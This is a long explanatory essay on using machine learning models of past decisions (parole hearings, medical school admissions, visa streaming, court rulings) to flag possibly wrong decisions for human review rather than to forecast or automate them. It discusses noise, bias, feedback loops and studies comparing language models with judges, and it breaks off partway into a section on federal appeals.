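# Using machine learning to correct past decisions rather than to forecast them

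## What is the difference between predicting a decision and correcting one?

A machine learning program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Courts, parole boards, hospitals, universities and benefits offices have many examples because they keep records of their decisions and sometimes of what happened to people afterwards. A program can learn from these records to predict the next decision. A lawyer can use the prediction to advise a client, and a government can use it in place of an official's decision. An auditor can also run the program on last year's files to find decisions it would not have predicted, suspecting that some of them were wrong. All three may use the same model, but they differ in what they take a surprising decision to mean.

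The usual technique is supervised learning. An analyst gathers past cases and records each one's features (age, offence, years served) and a label, the thing to predict. A fitting procedure then searches for the pattern that links features to label with the least error. Given the features of a new, unlabelled case, the fitted model outputs a number, often a probability. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, class this as inductive reasoning, the drawing of general rules from particular examples. They illustrate one of its limits with a skilled driver who buys a red sports car and pays a high premium because other owners of such cars crash more often. The driver's skill doesn't lower the premium because the insurer has no record of it.

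### Parole hearings in California

Parole in California makes a good worked example because the records are public and a wrong decision can keep someone in prison for years longer. In *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, Laqueur and Venancio counted more than 35,000 people in the state serving life sentences with the possibility of parole, over a quarter of its prison population at the time. They have no fixed release date, and each must persuade the Board of Parole Hearings that release would be safe.

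*The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021), which proposes auditing parole decisions by machine, describes how a hearing runs. One commissioner and a deputy question the candidate about early life, the crime, conduct in prison and plans for release. The commissioner then announces a decision and the reasons for it. By law the board should normally grant parole, and may refuse it only to a candidate who poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. But the regulations list fifteen factors to weigh, many of them vague. One is whether the crime showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering", and two commissioners could easily differ over that. A refused candidate waits between three and fifteen years for the next hearing. The board has to make a transcript of every hearing public, but most transcripts run to 100 or 150 pages, so hardly anyone can compare one case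 with hundreds of others by reading.

Bell and colleagues put the volume at about 6,000 hearings a year, which matches the 6,061 that the California Board of Parole Hearings scheduled in 2019. But many scheduled hearings don't end in a decision. According to the board's *Report of Significant Events* (2026), it scheduled 7,882 hearings in 2025 and decided only 3,458. Prisoners waived 2,181 hearings and conceded unsuitability without a hearing in another 598 cases. The rest were postponed, cancelled or continued. The board granted parole in 832 of its decisions (24%) and denied it in 2,626 (76%).

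A decision becomes final within 120 days, and the governor then has 30 days to act on it, according to the state corrections department's *What to Expect After a Parole Suitability Hearing*. The governor can reverse the board in murder cases, but in other life cases can only send the matter to the full board for a vote. This power covers denials as well as grants, according to the department's guide to *The Parole Hearing Process*, but staff who worked on these reviews told Bell and colleagues in 2019 that the governor's office examined every grant and, for lack of resources, only a small fraction of denials. A prisoner who is denied parole can ask the board or a court to review the decision, but has no right to an appointed lawyer for this, and a court will intervene only if the record contains "no modicum" of evidence of current danger. About three in four decisions are denials, which rarely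 get a second review if the governor's office still works this way.

The board reviews past denials when it has a particular reason to. In 2025 it learned that some drug tests might have falsely shown opiates. Its lawyers began with 461 hearings at which the board had refused people on medication-assisted treatment. They narrowed these to 99 people with a positive opiate test in the suspect months, and read the transcripts to see how much the test had influenced the decision. They sent 15 cases on for administrative review, and 13 of those people were referred for a new hearing. The lawyers did this without machine learning because they knew what might have gone wrong and could list the cases it might have affected. The case for using a model is that it might produce such a list when nobody yet knows what went wrong.

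### The decision and the outcome

A model of parole can use either of two labels. The decision label, D, is 1 if the board granted parole and 0 if it refused. The outcome label, Y, records what happened later. For example, Y could be 1 if the person received a new conviction within three years of release and 0 if not.

The board's statistics are enough to build a crude model of D. Its psychologists rate candidates' risk of future violence, and in 2025 commissioners granted parole at 53% of the hearings for people with a low rating, 25% for a moderate rating and 1% for a high one. A model with the rating as its only feature would output 0.53, 0.25 or 0.01.

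Suppose the panel refuses parole to an imaginary candidate with a low rating, so that D = 0. The refusal is unsurprising if the model predicted 0.53. The analyst then adds features showing that the man has served over 25 years, completed more than 15 rehabilitation programmes and kept a clean disciplinary record for the past five years. Bell and colleagues imagine that the board grants parole in 90% of cases with this same combination. The model of D now outputs 0.90, which makes the refusal look odd.

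A model of Y gives a very different number for the same man. Between fiscal years 2011–12 and 2019–20, 6,220 people left prison after the board granted them parole from a life sentence. Within three years, 166 of them (2.7%) had a new conviction, and 30 (0.5%) had one for a felony against a person. A model of Y with no features would output about 0.03 for everybody, and adding features such as age would raise or lower that figure.

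The 0.90 describes how often commissioners release men like this one, not how safe he is. The 0.03 describes the people they released. If commissioners had been refusing safe candidates of some type for decades, a model of D would output a low number for that type, and no one could tell from the number that the refusals were mistaken.

The records also have different gaps. Every hearing that reaches a decision yields a D, but Y exists only for people who were released, a problem statisticians call selective labels. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) could train their model of later arrests on only the 4,168 people the New York board had released, out of 19,713 who had hearings between 2012 and 2015. In other areas of law, there may be no usable Y at all. *Machines Finding Injustice* (2020), by the same two researchers, notes that no later event reveals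 whether a contract was breached or a workplace was hostile, whereas any court has a record of its own rulings.

### Four uses of one model

In the earlier example, the panel refused a man despite a prediction of 0.90. What someone with that prediction should do about the refusal depends on whether they are using it to forecast decisions or to correct them.

In forecasting, when the prediction and the decision differ, the prediction is treated as wrong. A lawyer might use a forecast to advise a client on whether to go ahead with a hearing or waive it. Prisoners already make this forecast without software, judging by the 2,181 waivers. One miss proves little, because a prediction of 0.90 should fail one time in ten. If misses accumulate, the lawyer gets a better model. The lawyer never concludes from a miss that the panel was wrong.

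When a model replaces the panel, the institution picks a cut-off, perhaps 0.5, and the man goes home because 0.90 is above it. Differences between the model's output and human decisions show up only during testing, because no human decides the cases once the system is running. In testing, the builders compare the output with old human decisions and count each mismatch as the model's error.

Someone using the model for diagnosis treats the gap between 0.90 and a refusal only as a reason to read the transcript, since the panel may have heard something that the recorded features leave out. Bell and colleagues stress that a flagged decision may turn out to be a good response to unusual facts. Laqueur and Copus (2020) propose that courts use predictions of D in this way to choose which rulings get a full appeal. A model of Y can also be used for diagnosis. The New York study used one to judge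 how well the parole board had been deciding, and explicitly did not advocate the model as a guide for commissioners.

The remaining use is to improve future decisions. The commissioner still makes the ruling, but she sees the prediction first, and if she is inclined to refuse parole despite a prediction of 0.90, she can ask herself why. Existing tools of this kind mostly predict Y. Berk (2016) describes forecasts that were built from corrections data using random forests, a machine learning method, and were meant to help Pennsylvania's parole board make better release decisions. Training can also improve decisions, though more slowly. California's board has its lawyers give commissioners feedback on past hearings, and held 21 such consultations in 2025. These sessions could draw on patterns from a model of D.

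Forecasting means predicting what will be decided, or what will happen, in order to prepare for it. Correction means using predictions to find, explain or reverse past decisions that may have been wrong, and its core is diagnosis. When a prediction and a decision disagree, a forecaster doubts the model, while a reviewer doubts the decision, at least until they have read the file. The reviewer then relies on a fresh human judgement, the second look, rather than on the model or the original panel. The second look has to settle whether the decision was a mistake in the fairly demanding sense that it was wrong given what could be known and the aims that applied at the time.

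### Three forms of automation, and why correction is none of them

Most writing about algorithms in public decisions concerns automation, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan divide into three forms.

One kind of automation turns existing rules into software, such as an agency's written criteria for a benefit. It involves no machine learning, but it can still go badly. For example, a system for allocating home care asked whether the applicant had any foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an applicant who was an amputee.

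Another form copies informal judgement. A school has no written formula for grading essays but has thousands of essays graded by teachers, so it trains a model on those grades and uses it to mark the next batch. This is a model of D used as a replacement. It may smooth out differences between strict and lenient teachers, but it may also reach similar grades in a way no teacher would accept, such as rewarding sophisticated vocabulary regardless of whether the argument is coherent.

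The third form, called predictive optimisation, ignores past judgements and learns whatever rule best predicts a chosen target. A college might admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades. This is a model of Y, so people argue about whether the target was the right one rather than how to weigh the criteria. Police forces that want to predict crime, for instance, tend to settle for predicting arrests because they have records of arrests.

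In all of these, the software supplies either the decision on the next case or the rule for making it. In corrective use, a person has already decided without the model's help, and a person will settle whether the decision stands. The essay model could be used this way too: teachers would keep grading, and the school would send an essay to a second teacher whenever the grade was far from the model's prediction. The data and the fitting would be the same as for the automatic grader. The choice of which essays get a second reading would still be automated, so a pupil whose unfair grade was close to the prediction would not benefit.

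### Noise and bias

Decisions can go wrong through noise or bias. Noise is variation between decisions on similar cases that is caused by chance. In their 2020 article, Laqueur and Copus list several possible sources, including which judge drew the case, the time of day and whether the judge's football team won the night before. Bell and colleagues imagine a commissioner who reacts more strongly than her colleagues to crimes against children. Her reaction is consistent, but it adds noise because chance determines which cases she hears. Bias is an error that leans the same way across many decisions, for example against one group, regardless of who is deciding.

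Two hypothetical boards illustrate the difference. Each hears 200 candidates, 100 from each of two groups, who are alike in everything that should matter. Each board randomly assigns its candidates to its two commissioners.

| | Grants in group 1 | Grants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy board, commissioner A | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Noisy board, commissioner B | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Biased board, commissioner A | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
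| Biased board, commissioner B | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Both boards grant parole to 60 people out of 200, so the overall rate can't be used to tell them apart. On the noisy board, a candidate's chances can double depending on the commissioner, and group makes no difference. On the biased board, the commissioners always agree, but members of group 2 are half as likely to be granted parole as members of group 1. Real records are harder to interpret because candidates also differ in other ways that bear on release. California's grant rates in 2025 were 23% for Black candidates, 25% for Latino candidates and 22% for white candidates, but near-equal rates like these can hide a bias if the groups differ in those ways.

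Suppose an analyst fits a model of D to each invented board and leaves out the commissioner's name. For the noisy board, the model outputs 0.30 for every candidate because the luck of which commissioner a candidate gets averages out. For the biased board, if the features include group or anything closely correlated with it, the model outputs 0.40 for group 1 and 0.20 for group 2. Refusals in group 2 then look more normal than refusals in group 1, even though the board treats group 2 unfairly.

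## When is it acceptable for a model to reproduce past decisions?

The model of the biased board is accurate, so a lawyer with a client in group 2 could use it to learn that the chance of parole is only 0.20. But an official who used the same number to decide the next case would continue the unfairness. An accurate model of past decisions can therefore be acceptable for one user and harmful for another, depending on what the decisions were meant to get right and who had the authority to settle that.

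### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list and the basket differ, the detective changes his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains. Anscombe imagines the man's wife pointing out that he has bought margarine when butter was on the list. Crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine" would not correct his mistake. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

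To forecast the board's decisions, an analyst fits a model to its past decisions and corrects the model if the board then decides differently. When the model is used to correct past decisions, a mismatch may instead count against the decision.

A shopping list has authority over what goes in the basket because someone wrote it to settle what the shopper should buy. A model of past decisions lacks that authority because it is more like a detective's record of what he bought on thousands of trips, which an auditor now proposes to use to check the basket. Suppose the record shows butter on nine trips out of ten, and today the basket holds margarine. The shopper may have made a mistake, he may have had a different list today, or margarine may always have been on the list and he has been buying butter by mistake for years. The auditor would have to look at the list to find out which.

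A public decision has a standard that the decision maker had to meet, much as a shopper may have a list to follow. Copying past decisions is harmless if the model's user only wants to predict what the shopper will buy. It is also acceptable if the shopper may buy whatever he likes, because his choices are then the standard. Copying is risky when the standard comes from somewhere else, such as a doctor who has put him on a diet. What he buys is then only a rough guide to the diet, and a model that copies his purchases also copies his lapses.

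### Forecasting what a court will do

A lawyer whose client is thinking of suing wants to know what the court will decide. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, built a theory of law on this need in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He argued that people pay lawyers because courts command the force of the state and people want to know when it will be used against them. He defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

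The best model for advising clients on how a court will rule is one that accurately reproduces the court's decisions, including their faults. If a judge is hard on a certain kind of claimant, the client needs to know, and removing that bias from the model would send people into court with false hopes. An accurate forecast can still have side effects. Lawyers might turn away the clients a court treats badly, and the court would then hear fewer of their cases, but making the forecast less accurate would be a poor remedy.

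Holmes's definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do suits lawyers better than judges. H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge treats a legal rule as a reason for her ruling, not as a prediction of it. If she followed a forecast of her ruling, the forecast would come true whatever it was. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, accept that judges who used such forecasts might make fewer errors in the long run. But lawyers would first have to agree that reducing errors overall matters more than justice in the particular case. Bex and Prakken argue that if a forecasting program can help a judge with a single case at all, it does so by explaining its prediction rather than by making it.

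Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, show what real forecasting can achieve. Their model uses random forests, which combine many decision trees, and changes over time. Tested on 28,000 case outcomes and 240,000 votes by individual justices between 1816 and 2015, it got more than 70% right, according to Illinois Tech's *Researchers Predict SCOTUS Decisions With Improved Accuracy*. But over the past century it did only slightly better, by nearly 5%, than a baseline that ignores the details of the case and that the researchers had tuned with hindsight.

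Many other studies report far higher scores, but few of them forecast anything. In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023) separate three tasks that researchers tend to group together as prediction. The first is finding the verdict in the text of a judgment. The second is classifying judgments by outcome from the rest of their text, such as the court's statement of the facts. The third, and the only one that helps a client, is forecasting a ruling from documents that existed beforehand.

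Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, went through 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 with data suitable for forecasting. Most of the others used the facts as the judges had written them up, after deciding whom to believe and which facts mattered. The difference is large. In one experiment on the European Court of Human Rights, the best model scored 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments and 0.64 on facts the court had published soon after receiving the complaint. (These are F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases in one number with a maximum of 1.)

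Someone auditing old rulings can use documents that judges wrote afterwards, but has a different reason to distrust them. If a judge described the facts to fit the ruling, a model trained on such descriptions will rate the ruling as highly probable even if it was a bad decision, and the audit will miss it. Parole transcripts are better material because they record the questions and answers that came before the decision, though the commissioner still chose the questions.

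Those who accept forecasting for lawyers often don't accept it for judges. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) accepts that a well-tested program could warn attorneys of weaknesses in a brief, because they can ignore the warning, but opposes using one for decisions or final recommendations. Medvedeva and McBride go further, saying that judges shouldn't even compare a proposed ruling with a prediction. That would rule out showing a commissioner the model's prediction of 0.90 before she refuses parole.

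### When the decision sets the standard

Suppose a town library lets one librarian choose the novels for its front window, with no criteria to meet. A model trained on her past choices can acceptably fill the window while she is on holiday, because those choices are the only standard. If she later says that her taste has changed, or that she put one of those books there by accident, her word should override the model's output, because she is the authority on what she wanted. But if it turned out that she had never picked a book by a Black author, the town's equality policy would apply, and her past choices would no longer be enough to justify the model's selections.

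Few decisions about people give the decision maker this much discretion. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach has the authority to choose and uses it consistently, but sneaker colour doesn't help the team win races, which is the purpose of the choice. A model that copied the coach perfectly would therefore copy a bad method. They add that people expect good reasons from employers and lenders too, even where the law lets private firms choose more or less as they like.

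In common-law countries, a court ruling becomes a precedent, so a court that answers a new question partly creates the standard for later cases. But appeal courts also overturn rulings as wrong, which would make no sense if every ruling were right by definition. A parole board has much less power to set the standard. The law sets the test for release, and the board can misapply it.

### When the decision is only evidence

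Most decisions that people want to automate are like parole in this respect. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, doesn't make the patient ill. If a hospital's doctors often missed heart attacks in women, a model trained on their diagnoses would learn to miss them too, and it would score highly when tested against other diagnoses by the same doctors.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London faced this problem in its admissions. About 12 people applied for each of its 150 places, and the school interviewed roughly a quarter of them. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to do the initial selection. It was meant to save work and, with luck, remove inconsistencies between selectors. Franglen studied how the staff made their choices, wrote rules to match, and adjusted them until, by 1979,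 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The school cooperated with the inquiry, tried to trace the people affected, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

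Franglen's program wasn't machine learning, since a person adjusted its rules by hand, but the procedure was the same in that the rules were adjusted until they matched past decisions. Up to 1979, the aim was to work out how the panel made its decisions. Every mismatch counted as the program's error, presumably including those where the panel had marked down a good candidate because of her name. The school then began using the program to select candidates. This may well have made selection more consistent, as Franglen had hoped, but the program could remove noise and still keep the bias. Its 90–95% agreement with the panel looked like a mark of quality, but was partly a measure of how well it had kept that bias.

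The editorial points out that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, makes a similar but more general argument in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), which is about algorithms that predict crime. Mayson argues that all prediction projects the past into the future, whether by a judge's intuition or a program's statistics, so an unequal past leads to unequal predictions. Throwing out an algorithm leaves the inequality in place, whereas keeping it at least lets people see the inequality and respond, for example by offering support to people with a high predicted risk instead of locking them up.

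St George's partly supports Mayson's argument. The human selectors had graded candidates for years, with some plausible reason behind each grade, and none of them had to write down that a foreign surname counted against a candidate. Franglen's program needed a rule for it. Anyone able to run the program could enter the same application under two different surnames and compare the scores, which is far better evidence than a suspicion about a panel. Most other London medical schools admitted a smaller share of ethnic minority students. At the Westminster, 5% of students had non-European names, against 12% at St George's. Nobody knew the shares among applicants, so these figures prove little, but St George's, the school with a program that someone could examine, may not have been the worst offender.

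The St George's program matched the panel's decisions by 1979, but the complaint came seven years later. The Commission criticised staff for this because many didn't know what was in the program, and others knew but didn't report it. A model can also show how past decisions were made without making new ones. St George's could have used the program correctively by building it, finding the surname rule and changing how the panel chose, without letting software reject any applicants. It is unclear whether anyone would have inspected a program that made no decisions.

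### The visa streaming tool

At St George's the bias went one way, from the panel into the program. The British government's visa "streaming tool" had a further problem, because its ratings could influence the data behind them. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced the tool in 2015 to sort applications by risk. David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined it at two visa offices. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, describes a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that led to a green, amber or red rating. An officer still decided every application, but managers expected much faster work on the green ones. These are the figures for visit visas at Croydon:

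| Rating | Applications, January–February 2017 | Refused | Expected decisions per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 |

The Home Office's visa streaming tool rated applicants partly by nationality. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities, and applicants from a listed country automatically got a red rating. A country could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", such as visitors overstaying or working illegally. Refused visa applications also counted as adverse events, so past refusals could help put a country on the list.

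Suppose, for example, that applicants of two nationalities are equally good, and that officers would refuse 10% of each if they saw no ratings. One nationality is put on the list after a bad year, and the red ratings make officers warier, so they now refuse 15% of its applicants. For every 1,000 applications, refusals alone now add 150 adverse events to the listed nationality's record, compared with 100 for the other. If the threshold for the list is 120, the listed nationality will never come off it.

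No court decided whether this happened in practice. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, brought a legal challenge alleging race discrimination and feedback loops. The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated, but in August, before the case was heard, it agreed to stop using it. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The challenge did end the tool's use, but the allegations were not tested. The gap in refusal rates doesn't prove them, since a tool that was good at identifying weak applications would produce a similar gap. Bolt's later inspection, which EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency* summarises, found that officers did not refuse red applications automatically.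 Bolt was less sure that they judged green applications individually, since Croydon staff put the grant rate for these at 99.5%.

Managers mainly checked decisions that went against the rating, which were green refusals and red grants. Croydon had over 3,600 of these in two months and five managers to review them. Managers did not have to review decisions that agreed with the rating, except as part of general quality control. Officers had seen the rating before they decided, and they knew they would have to justify granting a red application to someone more senior. The extra scrutiny therefore fell on officers who had departed from the tool, even though sending mismatches for a second look resembles corrective use. About 3,300 refusals of red applications needed no such check because they agreed with the rating, and any refusals that came from unfair red ratings would be among them. When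 inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to defend them.

Neal (2023), who succeeded Bolt, reports in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that staff at first sorted applications by four questions about travel history, the cost of the trip relative to income, employment and length of stay. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, under a ministerial authorisation. Neal thought the new arrangement appeared to comply with equality law, provided the department kept it under review. Testing how well a tool matched past refusals could not have settled whether to use nationality at all, because that was a question of policy and law.

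### Scoring language models against judges

Researchers have recently begun to apply the St George's test to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model the facts of a case and measure how close its decision comes to the human one. This is the right test for a forecasting tool. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) reports a strong correlation between models' sentences and those of real courts, and suggests that models could help lawyers predict outcomes, assist sentencing judges and identify inconsistent sentences. The correlation directly supports the first use. To identify an inconsistent sentence, however, a model has to be right when it disagrees with the judge, but the test lowers its score whenever it disagrees.

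*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. It reports that the models agreed with the humans 56% to 68% of the time and that their recommendations had a consistent "rehabilitative bias". Calling this a bias treats the human decisions as neutral. If the models put more weight on rehabilitation than the humans did, either could have given it the wrong weight, and the agreement rate doesn't show which. The agreement rate also means little unless we know how often the humans granted parole. A program that refused everyone would have agreed with California's board in 76% of its 2025 decisions.

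Agreement also depends heavily on the choice of cases. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 40 models with 16 Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases. Most models agreed about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees, largely because many of the rulings were unanimous or nearly so. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models, all since superseded, on cases that had split the judges. The models sided with the court between 46% and 54% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. But some of the judges had also disagreed with the court, so a model's disagreement in these cases is weak evidence that the model is bad.

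*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) is more open about the problem. It compares models with 123 retired judges who sentenced the same two fictional offenders, and it uses the judges' average as the benchmark while granting that nobody knows the correct sentence. The models deviated less from that average than the judges did, but this doesn't establish the study's conclusion that the models are closer to any plausible correct sentence.

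Suppose five judges give 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 years for the same crime, an average of 6, and the correct sentence is 9. Their squared errors are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, which average 11. The judges' spread around their own average (noise) accounts for 2 of that 11, and the squared distance from their average to the correct sentence (bias) accounts for the other 9. A model that always answers 6 removes the noise but keeps the bias, so it does slightly better than the judges do on average. A model that always answers 5.5 does worse than they do, with a squared error of 12.25, even though it is only half a year from their average sentence and they are 1.2 years from it on average. A model's closeness to the judges' average shows that it is less noisy than they are, but not whether the model and the judges are all too lenient.

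An experiment can compare a model's decisions with people's without assuming that the people were right. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rerun a study in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The experimenters varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had some influence on the judges. If the model had been scored on agreement with the judges, this difference would have lowered its score. Varying the facts shows which ones affect a decision, and people can then debate whether they should.

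The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that the models' strict application of rules may be a weakness, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. In another exercise, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a case, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal errors, while the models applied the rules without a mistake, so disagreeing with the judges counted in the models' favor.

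Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, would reject agreement with past decisions as a test of a model even if the judges were excellent, because a model could accurately predict a good judge's decisions from patterns in legal texts without judging anything. This is a serious objection to using a model as a judge. It has less force against a model that only selects files for review, since the reviewer has to supply the reasons. A very high agreement score isn't even desirable for that job, because a model that matched every past parole decision would have no refusals to flag.

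## How can a model of past decisions pick out those that went wrong?

Ideally, a model for flagging past decisions would match a court's usual practice and mispredict only the rulings that came out differently by chance. Laqueur and Copus (2020) describe how to build such a model for appeal courts, which can fully review only some of the rulings below them. Courts now limit appeals partly through fees, paperwork and delay, which deter poor appellants as well as those with weak cases. They also have staff briefly screen each case, but this costs money and can miss errors. Laqueur and Copus propose having a program rank the rulings first.

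### From court records to a ranked list

The analyst starts by coding each of the lower court's favourable rulings as 1 and each unfavourable one as 0. The analyst should train the model on these decisions rather than on appeals, even when different judges will do the reviewing, because the lower court has decided far more cases and the appealed ones may be unlike the rest.

The analyst then removes any feature determined by chance, such as the assigned judge or the time of day. On the noisy board described earlier, including the commissioner's name would lower the prediction for the stricter commissioner's candidates from 0.30 to 0.20, making that commissioner's refusals look more normal than they should. Leaving out the name works only if cases are assigned at random. If the stricter commissioner heard cases at a prison for the most dangerous people, the low grant rate might be justified,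 and dropping the name would make sound refusals look odd unless other features recorded how dangerous the candidates were.

Other features can stay, including facts no judge would give as a reason. In *Statistical Precedent*, Copus (2020) applies the method to the US federal appeals courts. He argues that even the identity of a party's lawyers may help, because lawyers' views of a case affect whether anyone appeals it. Such features improve the predictions, but they may correlate with race or poverty, which matters if most judges share a bias.

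Looking up similar past cases would not work, as Copus shows with an imaginary appeal judge. She searches for civil cases brought by people without a lawyer and finds that her court reversed the lower court in 16% of them. To get closer matches, she adds the type of defendant, the trial judge and several other details, and gets no results. Removing two details gives her six cases, four of them reversed. Removing one more gives her 231 cases, 21 of them reversed. Her estimate of the reversal rate has dropped from 67% to 9%, and she can't tell which search was better. Ten yes/no features make 1,024 kinds of case, so 10,000 past rulings would include only about ten of each. A machine learning program instead tries many ways of combining the features and keeps whichever best predicts the outcomes of cases it did not train on.

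Testing on unseen cases guards against overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as patterns. In *Legal Overfitting*, Ayres and Listokin (2026) argue that judges and lawyers do something similar when they try to reconcile noisy earlier rulings and end up giving weight to details that don't matter. A model that had memorised the past rulings would flag none of them, so each ruling needs a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

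The degree of error is the absolute difference between the ruling (1 or 0) and the predicted probability of a favourable one. Laqueur and Copus read it as the estimated share of judges who would disagree with the ruling. The court ranks its rulings by this number, and people review them from the top down. The article illustrates this with three types of case, X, Y and Z, in which litigants win 90%, 10% and 50% of the time:

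| Case type | Predicted probability of a favourable ruling | Degree of error if favourable | Degree of error if unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a court decides 100 cases of each type, the 10 losses in type X and the 10 wins in type Y top the list, each with a degree of error of 0.90. The 100 type Z rulings come next, followed by the remaining 180, which score 0.10. A review office with time for 20 cases would read the 20 that most judges would probably have decided the other way.

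But luck matters most in type Z. If two judges decided the same type Z case separately, they would disagree half the time, compared with 18% of the time for types X and Y (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Each of the fifty type Z litigants who lose had an even chance of winning before another judge, but none of them reaches the top of the list, because wins and losses are equally common in type Z. Copus calls this instability and suggests that the court instead publish an opinion that settles the law for later cases.

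### Why trust the usual decision over the actual one?

The method extends judgmental bootstrapping, in which an analyst fits an equation that predicts an expert's forecasts from the information the expert used. The idea goes back to work on judging corn in the early twentieth century, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes named it in 1971. According to Laqueur and Copus, studies in many fields suggest that the equation often predicts the real outcome better than the expert does.

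An admissions officer might rate a file 7 on a good morning and 5 on a tired afternoon. An equation fitted to hundreds of the officer's ratings would give that file about 6 every time, because it keeps the officer's general policy and leaves out the effect of mood. If students with such files usually go on to perform at level 6, the equation is more accurate than either of the officer's ratings. But it also leaves out anything the officer noticed that was not in the file, so it does better only when mood adds more error than those observations remove.

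Laqueur and Copus accept that bootstrapping works poorly for complex rulings, because nobody can record everything a judge considered. They therefore try only to predict what the court as a whole would do, rather than recover the judge's rules. In other uses of bootstrapping, researchers could compare both the expert and the equation with what happened later, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Many rulings have no such later result, so the success of bootstrapping elsewhere is only indirect support for using it on courts.

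Laqueur and Copus argue more directly that many judges are better than one, using a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In the theorem, an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person votes correctly with probability *p*, above one half, and the votes are independent, meaning that one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

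With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.6 this comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. Larger groups do better, but if *p* is below one half the effect reverses:

| Number of voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
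| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Laqueur and Copus note that the main result still applies when some voters are more accurate than others, as long as the voters' average chance of being right is above one half.

Laqueur and Copus use the theorem to argue that the court's collective view is better than one judge's ruling. They imagine a court where every judge votes many times on every case, at different times of day and in different moods, and the combined vote decides the case. No court could do this, but they argue that a model can estimate the result because the past rulings came from many judges in many moods.

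The argument depends on how closely real judges meet Condorcet's conditions. Judges who had the same training and follow the same precedents are likely to share some errors, and a hundred judges who all make the same error are no better than one. In a 2008 article that Laqueur and Copus cite, the philosopher Franz Dietrich argues that nobody can justify both of the theorem's conditions at once. Across asylum claims in general, judges probably get more than half right, but their errors are not independent, because a misleading file will mislead most of them. For any one file, their errors may well be independent, but if that file is misleading, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. The model also departs from the theorem because Condorcet's voters all consider the same question, whereas the model relies on rulings in other cases that look similar on paper.

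### Testing the method on federal appeals

Copus tested the method on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, where panels of three judges decide whether to reverse a lower court. In earlier work with Ryan Hübert, Copus estimated that another panel could have decided at least 40% of the court's civil cases differently.

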